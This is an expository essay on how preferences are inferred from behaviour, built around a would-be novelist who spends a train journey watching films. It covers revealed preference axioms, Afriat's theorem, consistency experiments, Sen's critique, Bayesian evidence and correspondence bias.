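# Inferring preferences from behaviour, and why one revealing test can mislead

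## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working out what a person, an animal or a machine wants by watching what it does. Economists do this when they estimate demand from purchases, and psychologists do it when they infer attitudes from decisions. Engineers do it when they build a computer system to serve people whose wishes nobody has written down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises defining human values as preferences, lists the difficulty of this inference among the problems that defenders of that practice admit. The difficulty is much older than computers and also arises in everyday life.

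Suppose a woman says she wants to write a novel. She takes a ten-hour train journey with a laptop and no internet connection, and watches films the whole way. A man across the aisle, who has heard her talk about the novel, concludes that she does not want to write it, because if she did, she would have used the ten free hours to write. This reasoning is common enough. He is treating the journey as a single revealing test, a situation whose outcome shows what someone really wants.

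He may be right. Many people like the idea of writing a novel more than the work of writing it. But she may have watched the films for other reasons. She may have slept only three hours the night before, or the carriage may have been too noisy for her to concentrate. She may believe that the draft was lost with her old laptop, when a copy sits in a folder she has never opened. Perhaps she meant to start after the first film, and then after the second. Perhaps the novel is about a film director and she was doing research, or her sister was in the next seat and had asked for company.

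Each explanation predicts something different about her next free day. If noise or tiredness kept her from the novel, she will probably write once she is rested and in a quiet room. If she thought the draft was lost, a friend could get her back to it by telling her otherwise. Weak self-control is harder to identify, because a woman who keeps putting off the start may watch films in the quiet room too, and an observer could not then tell her from a woman with no interest in writing.

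### Four inputs, one observation

Four things jointly produce what an agent does (an agent being anything that acts). Its preferences are one. Its beliefs are another, and so are the options open to it. The last is its decision process, meaning whatever turns preferences and beliefs into an action, including any errors made on the way. In symbols, with *P* for preferences, *B* for beliefs, *O* for options and *D* for the decision process:

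action = *D*(*P*, *B*, *O*)

The man on the train sees only the left-hand side. He is like someone who knows that four numbers add up to twenty and wants to find the first, which he can do only by assuming values for the other three. To conclude from the films that she does not want to write, he has to assume, probably without noticing, that she knew the draft was there, that she could have worked in that carriage, and that she does what she most wants to do when nothing prevents her.

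The explanations above change different inputs. Her mistaken belief that the draft is lost changes *B*, and the noise changes *O*. "One more film" is a fault in *D*. After the sister's request, she wants to write as much as before, but for that day she wants even more to be good company. If the films were research, the man has misdescribed her action, since she spent ten hours working on the novel.

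Tiredness is harder to classify. It may have limited her options, since she couldn't write good prose that day, or it may have changed what she wanted, since a tired person ranks rest higher. Nothing in the ten hours shows which description is correct. Her wish to write was unchanged if tiredness only limited her options, but it gave way to something she wanted more if tiredness changed her preferences.

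### Preference, choice and policy

A preference is an agent's ranking of outcomes, though everyday speech about wanting is looser. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a paper that calls for joint research on how preferences shift, distinguishes a preference, which compares alternatives, from a desire, which has a single object. The woman told her friends of a desire to write a novel. Her conduct on the train is at most evidence that she ranked films above writing on that day and in that seat. Someone can want a thing a lot and still rank something else above it for an afternoon, so the man's verdict goes beyond what he saw, even if she made no mistake.

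People choose between actions based partly on the outcomes they believe those actions will lead to. For example, a writer who opens her manuscript might finish a chapter, or she might spend ten hours on sentences she later deletes. If she expects the second outcome, she may leave the file shut even though she would love to have the chapter.

A revealed preference is the ranking that an observer attributes to an agent based on its choices. The observer infers this ranking, although the name suggests that the choices uncover something already there. The inference depends on what the observer assumes about how the agent chooses. Gorman (2022) objects that the usual assumption, that people decide rationally, is often false, and that supposedly irrelevant changes in how options are presented can sway people. For example, if someone spends an afternoon watching films instead of working on a manuscript,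 part of the reason may be that the laptop opens on the film folder while the manuscript is four folders down.

A stated preference is the ranking an agent reports when asked. Asking avoids guesswork about motives, but as *Recognising the importance of preference change* notes, people may not report honestly, and the phrasing of a question can influence the answer. Gorman regards both stated preferences and behaviour as insufficient guides to what people actually prefer.

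That complaint relies on the idea of an underlying preference, which is what the agent would want without errors, pressure and ignorance. People usually mean this when they ask what somebody "really" wants. Philosophers and economists dispute whether it always exists. People also have preferences about their own preferences, a point that RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models from human judgements, credits to the economist Albert Hirschman. The woman on the train may prefer films to writing but wish she preferred writing. It is not obvious which of those two attitudes "really" refers to.

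A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The woman's policy would cover the quiet room and the free Sunday as well as the train, and the week after a friend praises her first chapter. The man across the aisle has seen what she does in only one of these situations. A single occasion can mislead even about very simple preferences. In the online post *gnōthi seauton. But how do you know how well you know yourself?*, a writer complains that listeners take the remark "I'm not hungry right now" for a dislike of the cuisine on offer. The same post suggests that anyone who says "I always" do something should recall the last five occasions, a quick check that the man has not tried.

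What an observer concludes can also depend on how closely they look. The essay *Urges vs. Goals* describes Joe, who studies for long hours and prides himself on his drive, but often doodles or gazes out of the window while studying. Two observers could both report the facts correctly and still disagree, because someone who looked in for one minute could well decide that Joe does not care about his future, while someone who added up his hours at the desk would decide that he does.

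### Why the free day looks like a good test

The core of the man's reasoning is still sound. Announcing a novel earns some admiration and takes almost no effort, so people with no intention of writing one can easily do it. How a person spends ten hours gives evidence that the announcement cannot, because time spent on one thing is lost to others. Edelman (2021) accepts this in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, even though he is looking for a replacement for revealed preference. He writes that choices show which priorities people keep when they face real trade-offs, that choices leave records others can verify, such as purchase histories, and that people who are neither introspective nor eloquent can make them as well as anyone.

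Behaviour is also easier to interpret when the person does not know anyone is watching. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) considers Alice, who chooses between objects knowing that someone is watching, and who cares what the watcher will learn about her. Her behaviour is then consistent with any preferences over the objects, because a concern for privacy could explain whatever she picks. To learn about her preferences, the watcher has to assume more about her, for instance that she adds the value of an object to a separate value for privacy. That assumption rules out some patterns of choice, so her choices can again count against a hypothesis. A would-be novelist who noticed the man watching might open her manuscript to impress him, or keep it shut so that he would not ask about it.

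Free time also removes excuses. A job and a phone are enough to explain why someone writes nothing on an ordinary day, but not on the train, where neither interrupts them. Seliger (2010), in *So you want to be a writer, or an entrepreneur, or…*, uses this idea as a deliberate test. He tells people who say they want to write a novel to turn off their internet access and phone, write the first chapter in about three days, and send it to him. He thinks one person has accepted the offer, and he never received a second chapter. He infers that most people who say they want to write a novel don't want to, because "if they did, they would start today".

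Unlike the woman on the train, Seliger's subjects know that they are taking a test, and they have to show the result to the man who set it. Someone who writes in private and dreads a reader would fail. The woman on the train faces no reader, but nobody has asked her to write that day, and she may never have thought of the journey as writing time. Seliger's last step also assumes that people who sincerely want something act on it at once, and some do not. The New Yorker's *Later*, an article on procrastination, retells how the economist George Akerlof meant to post a box to a friend and on each morning for more than eight months "decided that the next morning would be the day". An observer who applied Seliger's rule on any of those mornings would have concluded that Akerlof did not want to send it.

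Two personal accounts of working on trains describe opposite results. In *and the battery doesn't last very long*, a traveller recalls taking out a laptop on longer rides to work, but getting little done. The battery was weak, and the train had no sockets or wi-fi. Being unable to look something up often kept the traveller from getting much done, and sometimes from getting anything done. The missing connection was therefore an obstacle for this traveller, though the man across the aisle counts it as one excuse fewer. In *How I wrote my first novel during my daily commute*, Gambetta says he wrote the full text on the train in about a year. He credits part of his progress to a list of 80 scenes he had prepared, which meant he always knew what had to happen next. He got stuck mainly where he had left a scene too vague ("The protagonist escapes", with no word on how). These are two people's recollections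 and prove little about travellers in general, but they suggest that what someone does on a train depends on preparation as well as desire. A woman whose desire to write is as strong as Gambetta's, but who has no list, might well spend the day watching films.

The man also didn't see how she prepared for the trip. Edelman observes that an analyst of revealed preferences takes the options as given, although people assemble many of their options earlier, by deciding what to look for and pay attention to. He thinks we can often learn more about a person from the earlier decision than from the later one. The train had no internet, so the films must have been on the laptop, or in her bag, before departure. If she spent the previous evening collecting them and never checked that she had the manuscript, that supports the man's verdict, perhaps more than the ten hours do. If she packed her notes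 and the films had been there since last year, that counts against his verdict.

### Samuelson's proposal and his warning

The formal study of choices as evidence goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 article *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, one of a series of his papers that, according to the historian Backhouse, changed the terms of debate in several branches of economics. The article is about demand, or how much of each good people buy at given prices and incomes. Earlier economists had explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that each buyer tries to maximize. Over the decades they had dropped one assumption about utility after another, including that anyone could measure it. Samuelson complained that the remaining explanation was circular. A shopper buys tea because it gives her more utility than coffee, and the evidence that it does is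 that she buys it.

Samuelson proposed to start from the purchases themselves. According to Wikipedia's *Paul Samuelson*, he "imposed conditions directly on the choices made by individuals" instead of first postulating a utility function or a ranking. The main condition was consistency. Roughly, a buyer who takes one basket of goods when she could have afforded another does not elsewhere take the second when she could have afforded the first. The economist has an advantage over the man on the train, who has no list of what a tired woman could have written in a noisy carriage. Prices and income determine which baskets a shopper could have bought, so the economist knows what she turned down.

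Samuelson wanted such a theory to contain very little psychology. His 1970 Nobel lecture compares the economist with a physicist, who can describe a falling apple's path as the solution to a problem of minimising some quantity. The description helps with prediction, but no one thinks the apple deliberates. Understood this way, "she prefers films to writing" means that she behaves on trains as if she ranked films higher, which may well predict what she does on her next journey. The man across the aisle is making a stronger claim, about her mind and her sincerity, and he needs a different kind of evidence for it.

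Samuelson also warned against extending his theory to welfare economics, the study of what makes people better off. Edelman quotes him as writing in the 1938 article that nothing in it "touches upon at any point" that subject, except by exposing a confusion between the two. Later writers often made the extension anyway, and Edelman sees a respectable motive for doing so, since overruling people's choices looks like paternalism if they know best how to live their own lives. He answers that people may know best and still make choices, under pressure or with poor options, that do not express what they value.

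In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), Arthur Pigou, one of the founders of welfare economics, pointed out that the satisfaction people get when a desire is met does not always match the strength of the desire, even when nobody is pressuring them. They may be mistaken about what will please them. Citing the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, he added that how strongly a pleasure attracts someone is not an exact measure of how great the pleasure is. Some economists had hidden the difference by using "utility" for both desire and satisfaction. Each time she pressed play, the woman on the train may have wanted to watch the film more than she wanted to write, yet ten hours of films may have satisfied her less than writing three pages of her novel would have.

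## What consistent choices reveal, and why one choice reveals little

Samuelson's consistency condition depends on comparing what a shopper bought with what she could have bought instead. Suppose she spends her whole budget on one basket of goods when she could have afforded another. If she always buys the best basket she can afford, she must like the first at least as much as the second, and economists say she has directly revealed a preference for it. If the second basket would have cost less, she must like the first strictly more, because she could have bought the second and spent the difference on a little extra.

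The last step assumes that she always wants a little more of something. In their survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain why an observer needs some such assumption. Without it, any list of purchases fits a shopper who does not care which basket she gets. The man on the train has the same gap in his argument, because a woman who ranked films and writing equally that day might also have watched films for ten hours.

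Economists now call Samuelson's condition, that a shopper never reverses such a preference, the weak axiom of revealed preference. It compares only two baskets at a time, so it can miss inconsistencies among three or more. Suppose a shopper has 2 coins to spend on each of three visits and buys a packet of tea, then a packet of coffee, then a packet of cocoa. On the first visit, tea costs 2, coffee 1 and cocoa 3, so she could have bought coffee but not cocoa. On the second, coffee costs 2, cocoa 1 and tea 3. On the third, cocoa costs 2, tea 1 and coffee 3. No two of these purchases contradict each other, but together they put tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea, so no ranking fits all three.

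The generalised axiom of revealed preference closes the loophole by applying to chains of any length. A shopper satisfies it if no chain of revealed preferences that includes a strict preference leads from a basket back to itself. Circles made up entirely of ties are allowed, so she can buy two different baskets on the same budget without violating the axiom.

### A shopper who contradicts herself

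In one week tea costs 2 coins a packet and coffee costs 1, and a shopper spends 10 coins on 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee. The next week the prices swap, and she spends 10 coins on 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee. In each week, the basket she bought in the other week would have cost only 8 coins. So she revealed a strict preference for the basket with more tea in the first week and for the basket with more coffee in the second. No utility function that rises with the amount of tea and coffee fits both purchases, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

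She bought more of whichever drink was more expensive. This may have been a mistake, or a friend who drinks coffee may have come to stay in the second week. The test relies on her tastes staying the same between purchases, so if she fails it, an observer can't tell from the purchases alone whether she chose badly or her tastes changed.

The axiom also doesn't distinguish small failures from large ones. A shopper fails it whether she overlooks a saving of half a coin or wastes half her money. The economist Sydney Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index that measures how serious a failure is. The observer picks a number *e* between 0 and 1, and counts a purchase as revealing a preference over another basket only if that basket would have cost no more than *e* times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest *e* at which no contradiction remains. In the tea and coffee example, the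 other basket always cost 8 coins when the shopper spent 10, or 0.8 of her spending. If *e* is above 0.8, both comparisons count as strict and contradict each other. At exactly 0.8 they become ties, which the axiom allows, so her index is 0.8. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) interpret such a score to mean that some utility function ranks each basket she bought above every basket that was more than 20 per cent cheaper.

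*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can also miss a failure altogether. Suppose the shopper's second basket had cost exactly 10 at the first week's prices. She would still fail the axiom, since in the second week she passed over a cheaper basket that she had already revealed to be at least as good. But the first comparison no longer counts once *e* falls even slightly below 1, which removes the contradiction, so her index is 1. Such exact ties are rare when people can divide their money finely.

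### What passing the test establishes

Now take a shopper who faces the same prices but buys 2 packets of tea and 6 of coffee in the first week, then 6 of tea and 2 of coffee in the second. She spends 10 coins each time. The other basket would have cost 14 in either week, which she could not afford. Her purchases pass the test because she never had a choice between the two baskets.

A theorem that Afriat published in 1967 shows that if she passes, her purchases look like those of someone who maximises utility. A finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when it fits some utility function that is continuous, rises with every good and is concave (roughly, further packets never add more than earlier ones did). One direction of the proof is short. If a utility function fitted purchases that contained a forbidden circle, going round the circle would show that some basket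 has more utility than itself, which is impossible.

For the other half, one has to build a utility function from the purchases. Dziewulski and colleagues do so by giving each purchase *t* two numbers: *u*ₜ, the utility of the basket *x*ₜ, and *λ*ₜ, a positive number for what one more coin was worth to the shopper at that point. With *p*ₜ·*x* standing for the cost of basket *x* at the prices of purchase *t*, the numbers have to satisfy, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

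*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ (*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ)

When the axiom holds, such numbers exist. The utility of any basket *x*, even one she never bought, is the smallest of the values *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ (*p*ₜ·*x* − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ).

For the shopper who passed, setting both utilities to 10 and both values of *λ* to 1 works. With *T* packets of tea and *C* of coffee, her utility is then the smaller of 2*T* + *C* and *T* + 2*C*. Both of her baskets score 10, and nothing else she could afford in either week scores higher. But her utility could also be the smaller of 2*T* + *C* and *T* + 2*C* + 1, in which case the basket with 6 packets of tea scores 11 and the other still scores 10. Moving the extra 1 to the first expression reverses the order. All three functions fit her purchases, but they disagree about which basket she prefers. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives the general rule that if the purchases do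 not rank two baskets, directly or through a chain, a preference that fits them can rank the two either way.

More purchases narrow the possibilities but never reduce them to one. *It's complicated* (2026), a paper on whether people keep the same preferences when they form a couple, points out that a finite number of budgets can sort people into only a finite number of types. With the two tea and coffee budgets, leaving ties aside, every stable taste falls into one of three consistent types. Some shoppers reveal that the first week's basket is better, some reveal that the second week's is, and the rest reveal neither.

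### Why a single choice always passes

If the shopper had gone to market only once and spent her budget, she would have passed the test whatever she bought. Failing requires a circle that includes a strict preference, and her one basket cannot cost less than itself. More trips to an unchanged market would not help the observer either, because all her baskets would cost the same and the axiom allows ties. She can fail only if the price of one good changes relative to the price of another.

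The woman on the train divides hours rather than coins. She has ten to split between films and pages of her novel, and she spends all ten on films. If she does what she most wants, then she ranked the films at least as high as any other use of the day open to her. But the man cannot check whether she does what she most wants, because the only way to check it from behaviour is to look for contradictions between several choices, and he has seen only one. Watching her make a hundred identical journeys would not let him check this either.

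He would do better to observe her on several days, when the time she needs for a page or a film varies. A page might take her half an hour in a quiet carriage and an hour in a noisy one. If she wrote on noisy journeys but only watched films on quiet ones, she would contradict herself, as the first shopper did. If she wrote only in quiet carriages, she would seem to want to write when it takes little enough time. If he only saw her watch films for ten hours in a noisy carriage, he couldn't tell whether she would write in a quiet one or would never write, however little time it took.

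### How often random choices pass

Passing a test several times is better evidence than passing it once, but how much better depends on how easy the test was to fail. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced the usual way to measure this. According to R Documentation's *bronars*, the manual page for a program that does the calculation, the method simulates consumers who spend their whole budgets at random. The test's power is the share of simulated data sets in which it finds a violation.

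With the two tea and coffee budgets, a shopper contradicts herself only if each week she chooses a basket she could have afforded in the other week with money left over. A third of each week's possible baskets meet this condition. A shopper who spends at random therefore fails with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and passes eight times out of nine. So the second shopper's success is weak evidence that she was maximising anything.

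Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that the test becomes easier to pass as the number of goods grows, even though there are more trade-offs to get wrong. In their example with two budgets and two goods, about 82 per cent of the possible choices pass, and adding a third good raises this to about 95 per cent. They prove that with a fixed number of observations, the share that passes approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as goods are added, as long as relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying between goods. A contradiction requires the shopper to concentrate her spending on particular goods, and most ways of dividing a budget among many goods spread it thinly. They compare this to tossing many coins, where nearly all sequences have about as many heads as tails. So the more things a person could have done in a record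 of ordinary life, the less an observer learns from finding no contradiction in it, unless the number of observations grows too.

This measure of power has a weakness, because few people shop at random. A test might catch every random shopper and still miss one who follows a silly rule. Random choice is useful mainly as a minimum standard. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) builds that standard into the test. It starts from the hypothesis that a consumer behaves randomly, and concludes that she approximately maximises utility only if her purchases give grounds to reject that hypothesis.

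### Budget experiments with real people

Researchers can get a powerful test by giving each person many different budgets. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this online with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions, dividing points between two accounts along a randomly drawn line that set a new exchange rate between the accounts each time. Only one account would pay out, and each had an equal chance. The researchers paid each participant for one round, at a quarter of a euro per point.

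The participants' efficiency index averaged 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random. The simulated participants averaged 0.659, and all of them violated the axiom at least once, so the test had the highest possible power. Among the real participants, 22.8 per cent had no violations, and more than half scored above 0.925, which only about 5 per cent of the simulated ones did. Most people chose far more consistently than chance would explain, but more than three quarters contradicted themselves at least once in 25 simple decisions.

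A participant can get a high score and still choose badly. If she puts every point into the same account, whatever the exchange rate, she is perfectly consistent and gets an index of 1. But she wastes money whenever the other account is cheaper, since both are equally likely to pay. Choi and colleagues found 29 participants who almost always did this. To detect such losses, they added to each person's choices a mirror image, with the accounts and their prices swapped, because someone who cares only about money and odds should choose the same way after the swap. The average index fell to 0.733. They also note that people may handle a hard problem by following a simple rule, in which case their choices can be consistent without revealing their true ranking.

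Choi and colleagues believe that the index measures a general ability to make decisions. In their data, a score one standard deviation higher goes with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for income and education. The results of Chen and colleagues make this harder to accept. In their first experiment, 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China made 22 similar decisions, and their scores were uncorrelated with how consistently they had bought meat and vegetables over 24 months. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, scores on three tasks (one about risk, one about sharing money and one about food) were moderately correlated with each other.

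Noise may explain part of the missing correlation. In the supermarket data, a whole month's meat counts as one good, and customers' purchases were more random than their choices in the experiment, varying with seasons and discounts. But the result held when the researchers used other indices and adjusted for the power of the test. A person's consistency in the experiment did not predict her consistency in the shop, although she made both sets of choices under a budget and the researchers scored them in the same way. The man on the train wants to generalise from a single day in a carriage to the woman's whole attitude to a novel.

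### The second-largest slice

All of these tests assume that an observer can recognise a contradiction from choices alone. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen denies this in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), arguing that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

His best-known examples come from good manners. A guest likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. He has chosen small over medium and medium over small, which breaks the weak axiom, although he knows what he wants and gets it both times. A guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes one when there are two, also breaks the axiom.

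Defenders of the consistency conditions reply that the observer has described the options badly. Taking the medium slice is rude when it is the largest on the plate, but not when a larger one is there. If these are two different options, the guest never reversed a preference between the same two things. This seems right about the guest, but an observer can describe options as finely as he likes, and the finer the description, the fewer patterns of choice the axiom rules out.

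Three slices give four possible plates with at least two slices: three pairs and the full set. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to take one slice from each plate.

| What the observer counts as part of an option | Patterns that fit a strict ranking, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| The size of the slice | 6 |
| Its size, and whether it is the largest on the plate | 12 |
| Its size, and everything else on the plate | 24 |

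If only size counts, the three slices have six possible rankings. Each ranking produces one pattern of choices, and the other 18 patterns, including the guest's, fit no ranking. If it also matters whether a slice is the largest on the plate, the medium slice beside only a small one becomes a separate option. It can rank above or below the small slice regardless of how the others rank, which doubles the number of patterns that fit to 12. If the description of a slice includes the whole plate, no option appears on two plates. Every pattern then fits a ranking, so no choice can count as evidence against the claim that the guest has one.

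The reply does not have to lose this much predictive power. An observer who knows the guest's manners can predict in advance that he will take the second-largest slice on the plate. Only one of the 24 patterns fits that prediction, so it is more exact than the assumption that he ranks slices by size in some order. The loss becomes serious when the observer adds features to the description after each surprise, because then no choice can prove him wrong. But the observer who predicted correctly relied on knowing the guest's manners, which he could not learn from the list of slices, and to that extent anyone who makes the reply concedes Sen's point.

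The man across the aisle has the same problem with the word "writing". Before he can draw any conclusion about the novel, he has to decide whether writing on a train and writing at home are the same option, and watching her on the train can't settle that. If they are the same, a day of films is evidence about both, and he would have to give up his verdict or explain the contradiction if she wrote all through the following Sunday. If they are different, her day of films doesn't show what she would do at her own desk.

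## How much evidence one test gives

The man across the aisle is right that ten hours of films are some evidence for his verdict, though they do not prove it. He can work out how strong that evidence is with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. He needs three numbers, which are invented here. Before the journey, he thought the probability that the woman wants to write was 0.7. The probability that she spends such a journey watching films is 0.4 if she wants to write and 0.8 if she does not.

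The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. Then

odds after the journey = odds before × P(films, if she wants to write) / P(films, if she does not)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the films under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Here it is 0.4/0.8, or one half. The odds fall from 7/3 to 7/6, which is a probability of 7/13, or about 0.54. So the man should be much less sure that she wants to write, but should still think it slightly more likely than not.

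The figure of 0.4 is the chance that a woman who wants to write would watch films anyway, for any reason from noise to weak self-control. The man probably never estimated it. He thought that someone with no interest in writing would watch films, which is true and explains why the other figure is as high as 0.8. But if women who want to write also watched films on 80 per cent of such journeys, the ratio would be 1 and he would learn nothing from the day.

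### Two journeys, or a journey and a Saturday

Suppose he sees her on another journey, and she watches films again. If the two days are independent, he halves the odds again, and the probability falls to 0.37. Six such journeys would bring it below 0.04.

Independence here means that, if we already know whether she wants to write, knowing what she did on one journey doesn't help predict what she did on the other. That fails if both journeys follow the same exhausting week. Suppose one week in three exhausts her, whether or not she wants to write, and she always watches films after such a week. After an ordinary week, she watches them with probability 0.1 if she wants to write and 0.7 if she does not. For a single journey, these figures give the same 0.4 and 0.8 as before (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.4, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.8). But the probability of films on both journeys is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1² =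 0.34 if she wants to write, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7² = 0.66 if she does not. The ratio is 0.52 for both journeys together, compared with 0.5 for one. The return journey adds almost no evidence, and what it adds very slightly favours her wanting to write, because films on both journeys make it more likely that she was exhausted.

Suppose that after the first journey he sees her write on a Saturday when she is rested. Say the probability of this is 0.5 if she wants to write and 0.05 if she does not, since few people spend a free Saturday on a novel they don't want to write. The ratio is 10, and the probability that she wants to write rises from 0.54 to 0.92.

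| What the man has seen | Likelihood ratio for all of it | Probability that she wants to write |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.70 |
| One journey with films | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Two independent journeys with films | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Two journeys with films after the same week | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| One journey with films, then a Saturday spent writing | 5 | 0.92 |

The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence a test gives, regardless of how long the test lasts or how telling it feels. The ratio depends on the result. If she had not written on the Saturday, the ratio would have been 0.5/0.95, and the probability would have dropped from 0.54 to 0.38. The same Saturday could therefore multiply the odds by ten or roughly halve them.

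The table also shows why an observer should vary his tests. If he watches her on another journey after the same kind of week, tiredness explains her behaviour as well as it did before. Her behaviour is easier to interpret on a Saturday at home when she is rested, because tiredness, noise and company are all absent.

### How people read each other's choices

People make inferences of this kind long before they learn any probability. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* summarises evidence that children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own, and that before they start school they notice when someone's choices depart from a random sample. If a woman keeps taking toy frogs from a box that holds mostly ducks, she probably likes frogs. The same choices would be weaker evidence if the box held mostly frogs, because someone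 picking at random would also tend to get frogs. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, found that children's inferences from such evidence match a simple model that economists use to estimate preferences from purchases.

Adults apply the same logic to harder cases. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich in it. If hers is the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. If it is also the only box with a cookie, she may have ordered it for the cookie. An observer who reasons this way starts with an assumption about how preferences lead to choices and works backwards. In the model that Jern and colleagues tested, the assumption is that people usually take what they like best, but not always. If *U*ⱼ is the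 total value to Alice of the things in box *j*, she picks it with probability

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ)

where the sum runs over all the boxes. The better a box is than the others, the more often she takes it, and between two equally good boxes she might as well toss a coin.

We can then use Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences from her choice. Jern and colleagues work through an example in which each sweet is worth 1 to the person choosing with probability 0.6, and 2 with probability 0.4. Their results imply the following probabilities that sweet X is worth 2 to her after she chooses, compared with 0.4 before.

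| She takes | She could have taken | Probability that X is worth 2 to her |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 0.40 |
| X and A | B | 0.45 |
| X | A | 0.51 |
| X | A or B | 0.56 |

When both bags contain X, her choice gives no evidence about X. Taking two sweets over one is weak evidence, since she may have wanted A or just more sweets. Even the most informative choice in the table, X over two alternatives, only raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.56.

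To see whether people reason like this, Jern and colleagues asked 85 students to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for X. For half of the students the items were sweets. For the others they were electric shocks, and the question was how well the chooser tolerated shock X. The model's order nearly matched the students', with a rank correlation (1 means exact agreement) of 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. A cruder model uses only the probability that someone who likes X best would make the choice, and leaves out the probability that anyone else would. Its rank correlation for sweets was −0.51, so it tended to reverse the students' order. The students, unlike the man on the train, were therefore considering more than one hypothesis. The evidence from shocks is weaker, because for 21 of 39 students a rule based on one simple feature of the choice, such as the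 number of shocks taken, predicted the ranking better than the model.

People also treat repetition as evidence. In another of the experiments, 30 participants judged that someone who had made the same choice several times liked X more than someone who had made it once. If people always took their favourite, repeating a choice would add no evidence. It does add evidence if chance affects each choice separately, and the model treats repeated choices as independent in this way. That may be close enough for bags of sweets, but an observer who treated two journeys after the same bad week as independent would count one piece of evidence twice.

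The students' task was easy in one respect, because the cards showed every option and mentioned no outside pressure on the person choosing.

### Essays written to order

Experiments by Jones and Harris (1967) suggest that people make too little allowance for such pressures even when they know about them. In one, reported in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. Some were told that the exam question required the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, some that it required him to criticise it, and some that he was free to take either side. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

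| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If students write whatever an exam question tells them to, an assigned essay gives no evidence of what they believe, so the gap in the bottom row should be close to zero. The readers took the assignment into account, but this only halved the gap. They also disagreed with each other far more about the assigned defence of Castro than about any other essay, apparently because some based their judgement on the essay and others on the instruction.

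Jones and Harris suspected that some readers had missed the instruction, so they ran the experiment again with 97 students and a speech for a college debate. This time, readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom of choice at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. They understood that he had little choice, yet the gap between the assigned speeches was still 17.6 points. Having readers write an assigned speech themselves beforehand did not help. In a third experiment, students listened to recorded speeches for and against racial segregation. They could hear the experimenter hand the speaker a list of ready-made arguments, but they still took an assigned speech as a sign of what he believed.

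Some debaters in the second experiment had produced a balanced speech despite instructions to attack or defend Castro. Readers rated a debater who had failed to attack Castro as more favourable to him (about 40) than one who had failed to defend him (33). But they thought the debater who had failed to attack him was no more favourable than one who had defended him under orders, even though resisting instructions ought to reveal a lot about a debater's views.

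Correspondence bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to infer a lasting attitude or trait from behaviour that the situation could explain. Later studies have repeated the result with other topics. *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire* reports a version with an essay on affirmative action, in which the gap was 2.0 standard deviations when the writer had a choice and 0.84 when he had none. Nalipay (2017), in *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes*, used essays about a reproductive health law with 145 college students in the Philippines. The gap was 20.7 points when the writer had a choice and 21.3 when he had none, which was not a significant difference. Nalipay also cites studies that found the bias weaker in the general American population than among students, and weaker but still present in Japan and Korea compared with the United States.

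The readers were not as clearly wrong as the name suggests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of students support Castro, that all of them would defend him if an exam question required it, and that 70 per cent of the other students would too. A reader who sees an assigned defence should then raise the probability that the writer supports Castro from 0.20 to 0.26, because only non-supporters would have refused to write it. The essay would give no evidence only if all the non-supporters complied as well.

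Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, base their defence of the readers on this point. They cite Morris and Larrick's 1995 replication of the Castro study, in which participants expected about 85 per cent of writers to comply and drew conclusions consistent with their own estimates. Real compliance may be lower. When another researcher instructed students to write in favour of a controversial school policy, only about two thirds did. In Walker and colleagues' model, a reader should disregard an assigned essay almost completely only if more than 98 per cent of writers would comply.

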